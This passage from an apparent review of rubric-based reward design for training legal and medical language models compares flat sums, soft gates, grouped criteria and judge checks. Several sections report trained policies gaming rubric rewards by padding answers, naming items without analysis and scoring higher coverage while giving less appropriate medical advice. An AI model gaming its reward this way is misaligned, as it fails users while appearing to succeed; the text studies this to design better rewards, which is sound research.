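$$0.703=0.5+Q+L,\qquad 0.437=0.5+Q-L$$

This gives 13.3 percentage points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*, so length was associated with about 66% of the original advantage over chance. With equal lengths, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent output about 57% of the time. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and length may have affected the rubric scores too.

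The 95% interval for the share not associated with length is wide, from 6% to 57%. Longer legal work may be better because it covers more exceptions and edge cases. But a policy can learn to add words more easily than insight, so a reward based on comparisons would need some control for length.

When an excellent output and an intermediate one were compared on a single positive rubric criterion, they received the same number of points about three quarters of the time. The excellent output received more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. This limits what better aggregation could achieve, because new weights or gates can work only with criteria on which the scores differ, and when they did differ, the excellent output scored higher only 57% of the time.

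Penalties also mattered when a model applied the rubrics. BigLaw Bench deducts points for each occurrence of a fault, which gives longer outputs more chances to lose them. GPT-5.4's average scores from intermediate to excellent were:

| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Without the deductions, the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate rose from 37% to 83%. For the lawyers, it rose only from 57% to 63%, so the deductions do not explain most of their difficulty. A designer could cap the total deduction for repeated minor faults while keeping a large deduction for a serious fault, such as an invented case.

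### A problem with rubrics, or with these rubrics?

Comparisons also did better than rubric scores for all eight language models that Yang's team tested as judges. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, favoured the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons but only 46.5% of the time with rubrics. The tests changed the judge but kept the same 30 rubrics, so they are good evidence that the result does not depend on who applies those rubrics, but little evidence of how a different set would do.

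These particular rubrics seem to have been a poor match for the test. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five of them and found that 67 matched one of the six qualities they had varied, but most of those 67 concerned completeness. A criterion that checks whether a memo covers a topic may give the same credit to a careful analysis and a superficial one.

A broader objection is that experienced lawyers recognise good strategy or persuasive writing without being able to list in advance what makes it good. The barristers whom Leith and Morison interviewed also relied on knowledge that a list of rules would miss. If this were the main reason for the result, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from comparing outputs, but they gained the least. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice favoured the higher level 55.7% of the time with comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics.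 For those with four to seven years, the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%. The groups are small, but the pattern better fits Yang and colleagues' other explanation, that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one.

The results are compatible with Gunjal's finding that rubrics help judges, because a rubric can improve on an unguided rating and still do worse than a side-by-side comparison. In Gunjal's experiment, models of every size were better at distinguishing an approved medical answer from a deliberately altered one when they had a rubric. But they rated each answer separately, so the experiment only compared ratings made with a rubric to ratings made without one.

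Yang and colleagues also question whether model-written rubrics would match expert ones in law as they did in medicine, because lawyers often disagree about the reference answer. They did not train a model with either method, so their results do not show which would produce a better model.

The time advantage may not carry over to training either. Scoring 16 answers to one prompt takes 16 rubric scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. At the lawyers' median speeds, the scoring would take 76 minutes and the comparisons would take 230 minutes. A designer could compare only some of the pairs, but about 39 comparisons would already take as long as the 16 scores. Model judges work much faster, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of answers.

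Comparisons may be most useful for checking a rubric before training. Yang and colleagues published the outputs and the lawyers' choices, so a designer can score the same outputs with a revised rubric and see whether the scores match the lawyers' choices more often. The test should include pairs in which the weaker output is longer, because a rubric that rewarded only length would put nearly all the original pairs in the intended order.

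## Rewards that respect dependencies between criteria, 2026

The rubrics in HealthBench, PRBench and BigLaw Bench do not link one criterion to another, so a designer who wants gates has to add the links. In 2026 several research groups added them and trained models on the resulting rewards. Their results seem to conflict. Hard gating did worse than a flat sum in one study, but in another, groups of criteria that earned credit only when all were met did better than a flat sum.

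### A graph of prerequisites

Lv and colleagues, who coined "false credit propagation", call their remedy GEAR. Before training starts, a small language model reads each prompt and its rubric and classifies every criterion as a core requirement, an optional extra, a penalty, or a condition for another criterion to apply. These roles rule out implausible links, such as an optional extra serving as a prerequisite for a core requirement. The model then labels each remaining pair of criteria as a weak prerequisite, a strong prerequisite, an activation condition or no link, and a final step deletes links until no cycles remain. The model receives no answers during this process, so the resulting graph is the same for every answer to a prompt.

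Each kind of link has a retention factor λ, the share of its score that a criterion keeps when the criterion it depends on (its parent) fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition. The formulas are

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr),\qquad r=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat q_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

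*p<sub>i</sub>* is the judge's score for criterion *i*, read as the probability that the answer meets it, Pa(*i*) is the set of the criterion's parents, and *q̂<sub>i</sub>* is its adjusted score. If parent *j* holds, which has probability *q̂<sub>j</sub>*, criterion *i* keeps its whole score. Otherwise it keeps a fraction λ of that score. The program starts with the criteria that have no parents and works down to those that depend on them. The result is the flat sum if every λ is 1, and hard gating if every λ is 0 and each parent either passes or fails.

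Penalties can also have activation conditions. For example, a rubric may deduct points for leaving out a medical disclaimer, but the deduction should apply only if the answer gives clinical advice.

In the trade-secret memo, suppose the damages criterion depends strongly on the analyses of both secrecy and the taking. If the memo omits secrecy, the damages criterion keeps 0.2 of its score, and the reward is (2 + 0 + 3 + 0.4)/10, or 0.54. The table compares the three formulas for different memos and judges, with full scores on the other three criteria. Hard gating counts a parent as failed if its score is below 0.5.

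| Secrecy analysis in the memo | Judge's score for it | Flat | GEAR | Hard gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 0 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Sound | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Omitted | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The memo in the second row deserves 1.00. The judge's uncertainty lowers its score by 0.18 under the flat sum, 0.28 under GEAR and 0.38 under hard gating, so the same mistake reduces the score more when the gate is stricter. But training depends on the differences between memos written for the same prompt. GEAR scores the sound memo 0.18 above the one in the first row, compared with only 0.12 under each of the other formulas. If the judge had given the sound analysis a 1, the gaps would be 0.30 for the flat sum, 0.46 for GEAR and 0.50 for hard gating. In this example, GEAR keeps most of hard gating's advantage over the flat sum when the judge is right, and it separates the memos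 more than either alternative when the judge is uncertain.

A soft gate depends on how far apart the judge's scores are. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may be right about two criteria yet score met and unmet cases far apart on one and close together on the other. If a judge gives 0.7 to memos that analyse secrecy and 0.3 to memos that don't, GEAR's factor for damages moves only between 0.76 and 0.44, so the gate never fully opens or closes. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their scores need not be accurate probabilities.

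### What the graph added in training

Lv's team trained two small open models on three benchmarks, three times for each formula, and a larger judge scored the results. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Benchmark | Flat | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (HealthBench) | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Writing (WritingBench) | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| Law (PLawBench) | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
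| Average | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |

The order was the same for the second model, Llama 3.1 8B, with averages of 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9. GEAR also scored highest when GPT-4.1 applied HealthBench's official scoring, which is a weighted sum. Training on the gated reward therefore raised this flat score more than training on a flat reward did, so the gain is unlikely to come from a test that favours gates.

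When the researchers rewired the graph at random, keeping the number and types of links, the average fell to 65.6, slightly below the flat sum. With the correct links but the same retention factor for every link, the average was 70.0. More than half of GEAR's gain thus came from knowing which criteria depend on which, and the rest from distinguishing the types of link.

A simpler fix is to write each condition into the dependent criterion's text and keep the flat sum, as in "assesses damages after establishing that the information was a trade secret". Averaged over both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR, so a designer who can only edit the rubric can expect an improvement. The remaining gap may arise because judges have difficulty with criteria that join two requirements, which were the largest group of wrongly credited criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues'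 study.

People checked 180 of the links. They accepted 91.7% as real dependencies and judged the type correct for 87.3% of those, so about 80% of the links were right in both respects. The audit did not look for dependencies that the model had missed. In 250 blind comparisons between answers from the flat and GEAR policies, people preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that did not tie.

GEAR also reduced the credit that criteria earned despite a failed parent by 96.5%. The retention factors for a single failed prerequisite would produce a smaller reduction, since they preserve at least 60% of the credit if the prerequisite is weak and at least 20% if it is strong. So most of the measured cases probably involved activation conditions or several failed parents.

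PLawBench's rubrics for case analysis average only four criteria and about two links. For the 29% with no links, GEAR is identical to a flat sum. According to the instructions for drawing links, a summary of the facts is often a prerequisite for legal reasoning, and citing the right statute often supports it. These links connect parts of a written answer, such as facts, law and conclusion, rather than elements of a claim, such as secrecy and misappropriation in Mason's case. The gain of 6.8 points on 50 legal test problems suggests that even this general structure helps, but the experiment did not test a graph of legal elements.

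### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the harm a flat sum does in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored its answers on HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" is the usual score on the criteria written for each question. "Appropriateness" is scored on separate criteria that practising physicians wrote and that were not used in training. One such criterion is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text.

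Under the flat sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. A language model applied the criteria, but its agreement with physicians' labels (0.62, where 1 is perfect) was close to the average physician's (0.65).

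Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal, in which judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, and attributed it to rubrics that omit important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it more to adding up the points for each criterion. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water may earn the same credit, but the reminder is much easier to write. To check this before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The last column shows ProRubric, the paper's own method.

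| Edit | Flat sum | Same criteria in strict groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | -0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | -1.4 | -5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | -0.9 | -0.8 | -2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the flat sum, an answer scores higher if it drops its key advice and names one more item. ProRubric awards fewer points for naming items and penalizes the needless test, but it deducts only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice, so it corrects that fault only slightly. Designers of legal rubrics could run the same check on memos in an afternoon by deleting the secrecy analysis or adding the names of three irrelevant defences.

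### Groups that count only when complete

ProRubric has a language model sort a rubric's 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical protocol. In triage, for example, the phases are ruling out emergencies, investigating the problem and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the whole group whatever else the answer contains.

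Let *c<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the answer complies with criterion *i*, by meeting a requirement or avoiding a fault, and 0 otherwise. Let *W<sub>k</sub>* be the total weight of the criteria in group *I<sub>k</sub>*, ignoring minus signs. The reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

A criterion now adds to the reward only if the rest of its group holds. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria and the policy meets each of the other three half the time, independently. Meeting the fourth adds an eighth of the group's weight on average, whereas under a flat sum it would always add a quarter. When the other three hold, it adds the full weight. In practice, the judge reads the group's description and returns a single yes or no, so the program does not multiply anything.

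The researchers also changed one thing at a time to find out what mattered. All the trained versions in the table start from the same model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Flat sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Flat sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Flat sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Flat sum, strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 |
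| Same criteria in strict groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, which fits the earlier argument that weights can't express dependencies between criteria. The penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness mainly by preventing the policy from learning much. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8.

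ProRubric still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The formula adds the groups' scores together, so extra material can still raise the reward. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

Another control supports Mahmoud's explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness under the flat sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as large a gain as grouping produced, and raised ProRubric's score to 43.1. The paper does not count the criterion as part of the method because it is almost the same as what the physicians' criteria test. Still, the missing criterion and the flat sum seem to have lowered appropriateness by similar amounts, and correcting both produced the highest score.

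In medicine, a model trained to imitate published answers that had scored well on rubrics beat ProRubric on appropriateness, scoring 66.3, and matched it on coverage. But it lost 5.7 points on a set of medical examination questions, where ProRubric lost almost nothing. Lawyers who already have a large collection of good memos have reason to compare the two approaches before building a complicated reward.

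The flat sum's effect varied by field. On a broader measure of appropriateness, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The science criteria require derivations, which a policy cannot satisfy by mentioning a term. The paper reports no tests on legal tasks, but a legal rubric may well have both problems, because a criterion such as "raises reverse engineering" resembles the medical ones and "analyses the secrecy measures correctly" is closer to the scientific ones.

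### Why strict gates lost in one study and strict groups won in another

The number of verdicts is part of the answer. Lv's hard gate combines separate verdicts on each criterion, and a mistake on any parent removes credit from everything below it. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict for each group of criteria, which avoids the compounding errors that make a strict tree fragile but doesn't show which criterion failed.

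Converting the judge's scores to pass or fail also seems to have hurt hard gating. Lv's team made GEAR stricter by raising every retention factor to a power. At the fourth power, failing a strong prerequisite leaves 0.2% of the dependent criterion's credit, and failing a weak one leaves 13%. This is close to a hard gate, except that a prerequisite scored 0.4 still leaves about 40% of the credit. This version averaged 68.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, against 64.0 for hard gating and 66.4 for the flat sum. The added strictness also lowered the average, which was 72.6 with the normal factors.

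HealthBench's graphs have almost as many links as criteria, so a criterion can lose credit because of a failure in a second parent or further up the chain. In 300 human-labelled cases, hard gating kept only 23% of the credit for criteria whose conditions held, while GEAR kept 65%. In ProRubric, a failure cancels only one group.

In ProRubric, partial credit within groups and one overall rating did as well as all-or-nothing groups, within the variation between training runs, so strictness does not explain its advantage. The paper does not claim that all-or-nothing groups are better. The two studies therefore agree that rewards improved when the value of a criterion depended on the others. Neither tested the other's method, and their scores are not comparable. Even within *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge gave the flat-sum policy's answers a coverage of 55.8 and another gave the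 same answers 32.1.

Grouping criteria avoids the need to label the links between them, but it can cancel the wrong credit. Suppose the trade-secret rubric has two groups, one for identifying the secret and analysing secrecy, and the other for the taking and damages. A memo that omits secrecy scores 0.50, the same as under hard gating. But it loses credit for identifying the secret, which is useful to the client even without the secrecy analysis, and keeps credit for damages, even though damages depend on that analysis. Moving secrecy into the second group would lower the score to 0.20. For legal work, the groups should follow the dependencies in the law rather than topic alone.

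### Gating the whole answer

Some reward designs give no credit if a single important criterion fails. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images, using rubrics that mark each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum, but it becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. It is also zero if the answer repeats endlessly or mixes languages.

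Under this rule, a memo that omits an essential secrecy analysis scores the same as a blank page. If all 16 memos for a prompt omit it, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from them, even though some may be much better than others. This is less likely with Yu's rubrics, which average about three criteria, than with PRBench's, which have 10 to 30.

The method beat training on the final answer alone by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points with three different training sets, averaged over 15 benchmarks. This comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed, because the method also uses code to check any criterion with a definite answer and rescales the scores within each batch of answers.

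A veto makes more sense for a fault that spoils the whole answer. *CARE* (2026) scores ordinary quality with a weighted sum and reduces the reward to zero only if the answer violates a criterion written to stop a particular form of reward hacking. *V-Rubrics* likewise limits its veto to confirmed pitfalls. In a legal rubric, citing an invented case could justify a veto, but omitting a damages estimate would not.

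Hard gates are also easier to justify when nobody is training a model on the score. *Interlock* (2026) uses them to measure how far AI agents got with long tasks. It multiplies each criterion's result by the results of its prerequisites, and a failed essential criterion zeroes only its own group. These zeros do no harm because the score only measures finished work.

### Credit for content that is not there

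All of these gates rely on the judge scoring the parent criterion correctly. In the last row of the memo table, the judge credits a secrecy analysis that does not exist, so every gate opens and all three formulas give 1.00. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this kind of mistake "vacuous credit". In its example, a patient with a new stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

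To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion. A stronger model then deleted everything needed to meet the criterion and left the general statements. As a control, the model deleted the general statements instead. The table gives the share of answers that kept the credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
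| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Some edited answers may still have contained traces of the required content, so these figures could be somewhat too high. But even the newer judge withdrew credit from fewer than a third of the answers. In a dependency graph built on such scores, gates would often stay open when they should close.

Fan and Yoon ask the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it (*u*<sup>sat</sup>), whether the required content is present (*u*<sup>cov</sup>), and whether the evidence supports it (*u*<sup>sup</sup>). The criterion's score is the lowest of the three:

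$$\rho_k=\min\bigl(u_k^{\text{sat}},\,u_k^{\text{cov}},\,u_k^{\text{sup}}\bigr)$$

If the judge wrongly gives the memo 1 for satisfaction but correctly gives its secrecy analysis 0 for presence, the criterion scores 0. GEAR would then reduce the reward from 1.00 to 0.54. Neither study combined the two methods, but they correct different mistakes and should work together.

The full method, which also revises the rubric's wording and weights during training, improved the accuracy of three small models on a set of medical research questions by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points over ordinary rubric training. But other training algorithms achieved most of the same gain, and one came within 0.4 to 1.8 points of the full method. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points on one benchmark and 2.6 on another. Fan and Yoon ran each version only once, so differences this small could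 be due to chance.

The judge can also be wrong about whether content is present. It would be safer to have the judge copy out the passage that meets the criterion and have a program confirm that the passage appears in the memo. Yu and colleagues do something similar for criteria with definite answers. One model extracts the answer without seeing the correct one, and code compares the two. When they removed the code, wrongly awarded credit for responses with no final answer rose from 11.5% to 15.1%.

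### Relations that GEAR leaves out

In GEAR, a failed parent can only reduce a criterion's credit, and several parents always reduce it jointly. Lv and colleagues state that the method therefore does not cover alternatives, mutually exclusive criteria, or non-monotonic relations, in which meeting a further condition can reverse an earlier result. The legal formalisms can express all three. For example, an acceptance condition assigns a result to every combination of the factors below it.

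Alternative grounds matter most for the memo. Suppose damages depends strongly on two criteria, one for breach of confidence and one for improper means. A memo that proves the breach and rightly omits bribery would keep only a fifth of its credit for damages. Lv's team tried using only the best-supported parent instead of multiplying all the parents together, and the average fell from 72.6 to 68.8. But they applied that rule to every criterion with several parents, including those that needed all of them. A legal rubric should use the rule only where the law accepts either ground.

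Mutual exclusion is needed when a rubric accepts opposite recommendations. If competent lawyers could advise either suing or settling, the rubric may have a criterion for each, and a memo that recommends both would get credit for both. If *a* and *b* are the scores on the two criteria, the formula *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) gives credit for meeting exactly one. GEAR cannot reproduce this formula, because meeting the second criterion has to lower the reward when the first is already met.

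GEAR can handle a simple exception if the rubric states it positively. With "counts each loss only once" as a parent of the damages criterion, double counting reduces the credit for damages. GEAR cannot handle an exception to that exception, because this requires another pair of alternatives. For example, if two separate thefts can justify counting two losses, the memo should keep the credit if it counts the loss once or if the facts justify counting twice.

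A designer can keep GEAR's soft gates and add the missing structure in code. Let *g*(*s*) = *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) be the gate for a strong prerequisite. With *d* for the damages score, *m* for secrecy, *b* for breach of confidence and *i* for improper means, the adjusted score is

$$\hat q_{\text{damages}}=d\cdot g(m)\cdot g\bigl(\max(b,i)\bigr)$$

If all the other scores are 1, a memo that proves only the breach keeps its full credit for damages, and a memo that omits secrecy keeps a fifth of that credit. GEAR's results do not show how well a policy would train on this formula. Before using it, a designer should check the judge on memos that prove neither ground, because mistakenly crediting either ground would open the gate.

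## Legal models trained on structured rewards, 2025 and 2026

GEAR's gains on PLawBench came from links between the general parts of an answer. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers trained models on rewards based more directly on legal material, including the issues that courts decided and the usual sentence for each crime. Most of these rewards draw their checks from legal structure, then simply add up the results.

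### Issue trees from Korean judgments

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIT, a set of 24,406 Korean district court judgments in civil and administrative cases. A language model turned each judgment into a tree. The root holds what the plaintiff asked for and what the court ordered. Each node below the root holds one party's argument and the court's conclusion on it, and the node's children are the narrower issues on which that conclusion depends.

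In one case, beneficiaries of a life insurance contract sued the insurer after a death. The contract covered only accidents that were sudden, fortuitous and external. These three conditions are sub-issues of the question "was this an insured accident?" Choking would have been an external cause, but an existing illness would not. The court dismissed the claim.

The model in training receives the facts and the plaintiff's request, and predicts the order with reasons. The judge then checks the order and every issue in the tree:

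$$\text{score}=5\,o+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,(2+3k_i)$$

Here *o* is 1 if the predicted order matches the court's, and *N* is the number of issues below the root. For issue *i*, *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer covers it and *k<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer reaches the court's conclusion on it. The order is worth 5 points, issue coverage up to 2 and issue correctness up to 3.

The criteria come from the tree, but the score doesn't depend on where an issue sits in it. Each issue is worth 5/*N* points, whether or not it decided the case. Suppose the insurance tree has four issues, the insured accident and its three conditions, and the claim failed only because the cause was not external. Three answers correctly dismiss the claim because there was no insured accident, but they discuss different conditions. The last column shows the score if an answer that never discusses "external"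 gets only 1 of the 5 points for the order.

| Conditions the answer analyses correctly | LEGIT score | With a soft gate on the order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| Sudden | 7.50 | 3.50 |
| External | 7.50 | 7.50 |

LEGIT gives the second and third answers the same score, although a lawyer would much prefer the third because only it explains why the claim failed.

To test the criteria, Lee and colleagues had two groups of Korean lawyers grade the same answers to 44 problems, with 300 issues in all. The two groups agreed strongly on the scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although half of the points depend on the order, which is probably the easiest part to check. The stronger language models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74, and a small one, Gemma 3 4B, at only 0.20. The researchers examined one model judge in detail and found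 it too generous, as it often credited answers that discussed a similar but legally different concept.

The data also leave out some of the hardest legal questions. The researchers removed cases about compensation for damage or shares of fault, where the court has discretion over the amount. A language model wrote each statement of facts from the whole judgment, so a court had already decided which facts mattered, as with the squibs given to SMILE.

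### How errors spread up the tree

Lee and colleagues compared models' conclusions on an issue with how they had handled the sub-issues below it. Models were wrong about the parent issue much more often when they had missed all of its sub-issues, or had reached a wrong conclusion on at least one, than when every sub-issue they covered was right. Wrong conclusions on sub-issues lowered accuracy more than omissions did. The first few sub-issues seemed to matter most, since accuracy differed roughly as much or more between covering under 20% of the sub-issues and covering 20–40% as between covering 20–40% and covering 80–100%.

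The pattern in these comparisons is what the tree predicts, and it suggests that points for a parent issue should depend on its sub-issues. The comparisons do not prove that a mistake on a sub-issue causes a mistake on the parent issue, since a difficult case can produce both.

The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B on the LEGIT score, using the larger Gemma 3 27B as the judge during training and a third model to score the final test.

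| Version | LEGIT score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 4.02 |
| Trained on the order alone | 4.31 |
| Trained on the LEGIT score | 4.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 4.82 |

The model trained on the full score predicted the order more accurately than the model trained only to predict the order. This is likely because the full score gives partial credit. The training algorithm compares eight answers to each problem. If the model gets the order right only 5% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in about 66% of attempts, and a reward for the order alone then gives it nothing to learn from. Points for issues still separate the eight answers, but a flat list of the same issues would do that equally well. The experiment therefore supports using detailed criteria but doesn't test whether arranging them in a tree helps. Each version was also trained only once.

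### Why did coverage fall?

Training on the LEGIT score raised the accuracy of the order and the issues, but the trained model covered fewer issues. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to the way errors spread: a wrong sub-issue does more harm than a missing one, so the model learns to leave out issues it is uncertain about. When they instead gave the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents, all three parts of the score improved.

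The formula doesn't reward such caution directly. In a case with seven issues, raising one and getting it wrong still earns 2/7, or 0.29 points, while leaving it out earns nothing. Leaving it out gives a higher score only if raising it would make the rest of the answer worse. Because the order is worth 5 points, even a small effect is enough. A wrong sub-issue lowers the expected score if it reduces the chance of a correct order by more than about 6 percentage points. If the policy would get the sub-issue right half the time, raising it earns 0.5 points on average, and the threshold is 10 percentage points.

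The explanation is therefore possible, but it holds only if discussing a sub-issue changes the model's final answer, which the comparison between parents and children cannot establish. A direct test would insert a discussion of a missing sub-issue into the model's reasoning, let the model finish the answer, and measure how often the order changes.

A simpler explanation is that the points for the order drown out those for coverage. Suppose the policy gets the order right half the time and covers each of seven issues half the time, all independently. The standard deviation of the order points is 2.5, and that of the coverage points is

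$$\frac{2}{7}\sqrt{7\times\tfrac14}\approx 0.38$$

An answer style that gets the order right slightly more often would then score higher than one that covers more issues. If decisive, narrowly focused answers tend to get the order right, coverage will fall even if discussing more issues does no harm. The designer could distinguish the two explanations by training on the issue points alone. If coverage then rises, the weight on the order probably caused the fall.

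Differences between the judges may also have contributed. If the training judge counted a passing mention of an issue as coverage and the test judge did not, measured coverage could fall without any change in the issues the policy raised. Scoring the same answers with both judges would show whether this happened.

### LexReward's elements and chains

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides the quality of Chinese legal answers into three dimensions. "Style" compares the wording with that of real judgments. "Element", which does not have its usual legal meaning here, covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. "Chain" covers whether the reasoning is well ordered, complete, correct and free of redundancy.

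The reward for each dimension is the average of its separate scores. Suppose an answer leaves out half of the necessary reasoning, but the rest is correct, in order and free of repetition. If it scores 0.5 for completeness and 1 on each of the other three measures, its chain reward is 0.875. A missing premise does not reduce the credit for the steps that depend on it.

The scores often tied, so the researchers used them to pair better answers with worse ones and trained a separate reward model on the pairs for each dimension. They then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,000 high-scoring answers, and afterward used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 problems. For comparison, they used a reward for the final answer alone, such as the correct charge or amount of money.

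| Training | Test for "element" | Test for "chain" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| Imitation only | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Imitation, then reward for the final answer | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Imitation, then learned reward | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The learned reward clearly helped on the first test, which averages scores on predicting statutes, charges and sentences, analysing cases and calculating amounts. The gain over imitation was only 0.41 points on the second test, which grades a chain of reasoning in civil cases and more closely resembles legal structure.

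Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to rewarding separate dimensions of quality, but their training runs do not isolate that effect. The learned reward also differs from the final-answer reward by giving every answer a graded score, and nobody trained policies with and without the order criterion to compare them. Their ablation, which removes parts of the reward to see what each contributes, tests the reward on a different task, choosing the best of five finished answers. The chosen answers scored 47.80 with all four chain criteria, 47.43 with completeness alone and 46.25 with order alone, while the five models averaged 45.41.

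A general-purpose reward model did nearly as well as the legal ones at choosing answers. It scored 50.19 on the chain test, against 50.46 for the legal reward model, and 68.04 on the element test, against 66.32. Training a policy with the general model would have been a useful control. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of the three dimensions and left how to combine them to future work.

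### Linking facts, articles, charges and sentences

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, built the relations between steps into the reward itself. Their method, Juris Policy Optimization, trains models to predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases in four steps: extract the facts, find the applicable articles of the criminal code, determine the charge and set the sentence. A larger model, which could see the real judgment, wrote example explanations for the policy to imitate. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

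$$R=0.75\,R_{\text{legal}}+0.0625\,R_{\text{structure}}+0.1875\cdot\frac{S_{FA}+S_{AC}+S_{CS}}{3}$$

*R*<sub>legal</sub> measures how well the answer matches the real judgment and follows the required format. *R*<sub>structure</sub> rewards the presence and length of all four steps. The last term measures consistency:

- *S<sub>FA</sub>* is the probability that a Naive Bayes model assigns to the chosen article, given the facts.
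- *S<sub>AC</sub>* comes from a table that records whether an article governs a charge directly, indirectly or not at all.
- *S<sub>CS</sub>* is high if the sentence is common for that charge in the training data.

The program calculates all three without a language model as judge. But the formula adds them up, so a consistent mistake can earn credit. Suppose a defendant borrowed a phone, ran off with it and was guilty of theft. An answer that cites the article on fraud, convicts the defendant of fraud and chooses the most common sentence for that crime gets full marks for both *S<sub>AC</sub>* and *S<sub>CS</sub>*. *S<sub>CS</sub>* also favours typical sentences, although a confession or a settlement with the victim may justify an unusual one.

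Of the three projects, this one comes closest to isolating the structural part. Kang and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-3B with different parts of the consistency term removed. In the table, 1 is a perfect score in every column.

| Reward | Articles | Charges | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 |
| Without facts to article | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.520 |
| Without article to charge | 0.920 | 0.908 | 0.513 |
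| Without charge to sentence | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.497 |
| Without any consistency term | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.481 |

The consistency term matters mainly for sentencing. The sentence score falls exponentially with the relative error. If every case had the same relative error, removing the term would raise that error from about 21% to 24% of the correct sentence.

Even this ablation removes two things at once, because the charge-to-sentence term both links two steps of the answer and gives the policy information about which sentences are common. A better control would keep the statistics but scramble the links, for example by assigning each charge another charge's range of sentences. Lv and colleagues did something similar when they rewired GEAR's graph at random.

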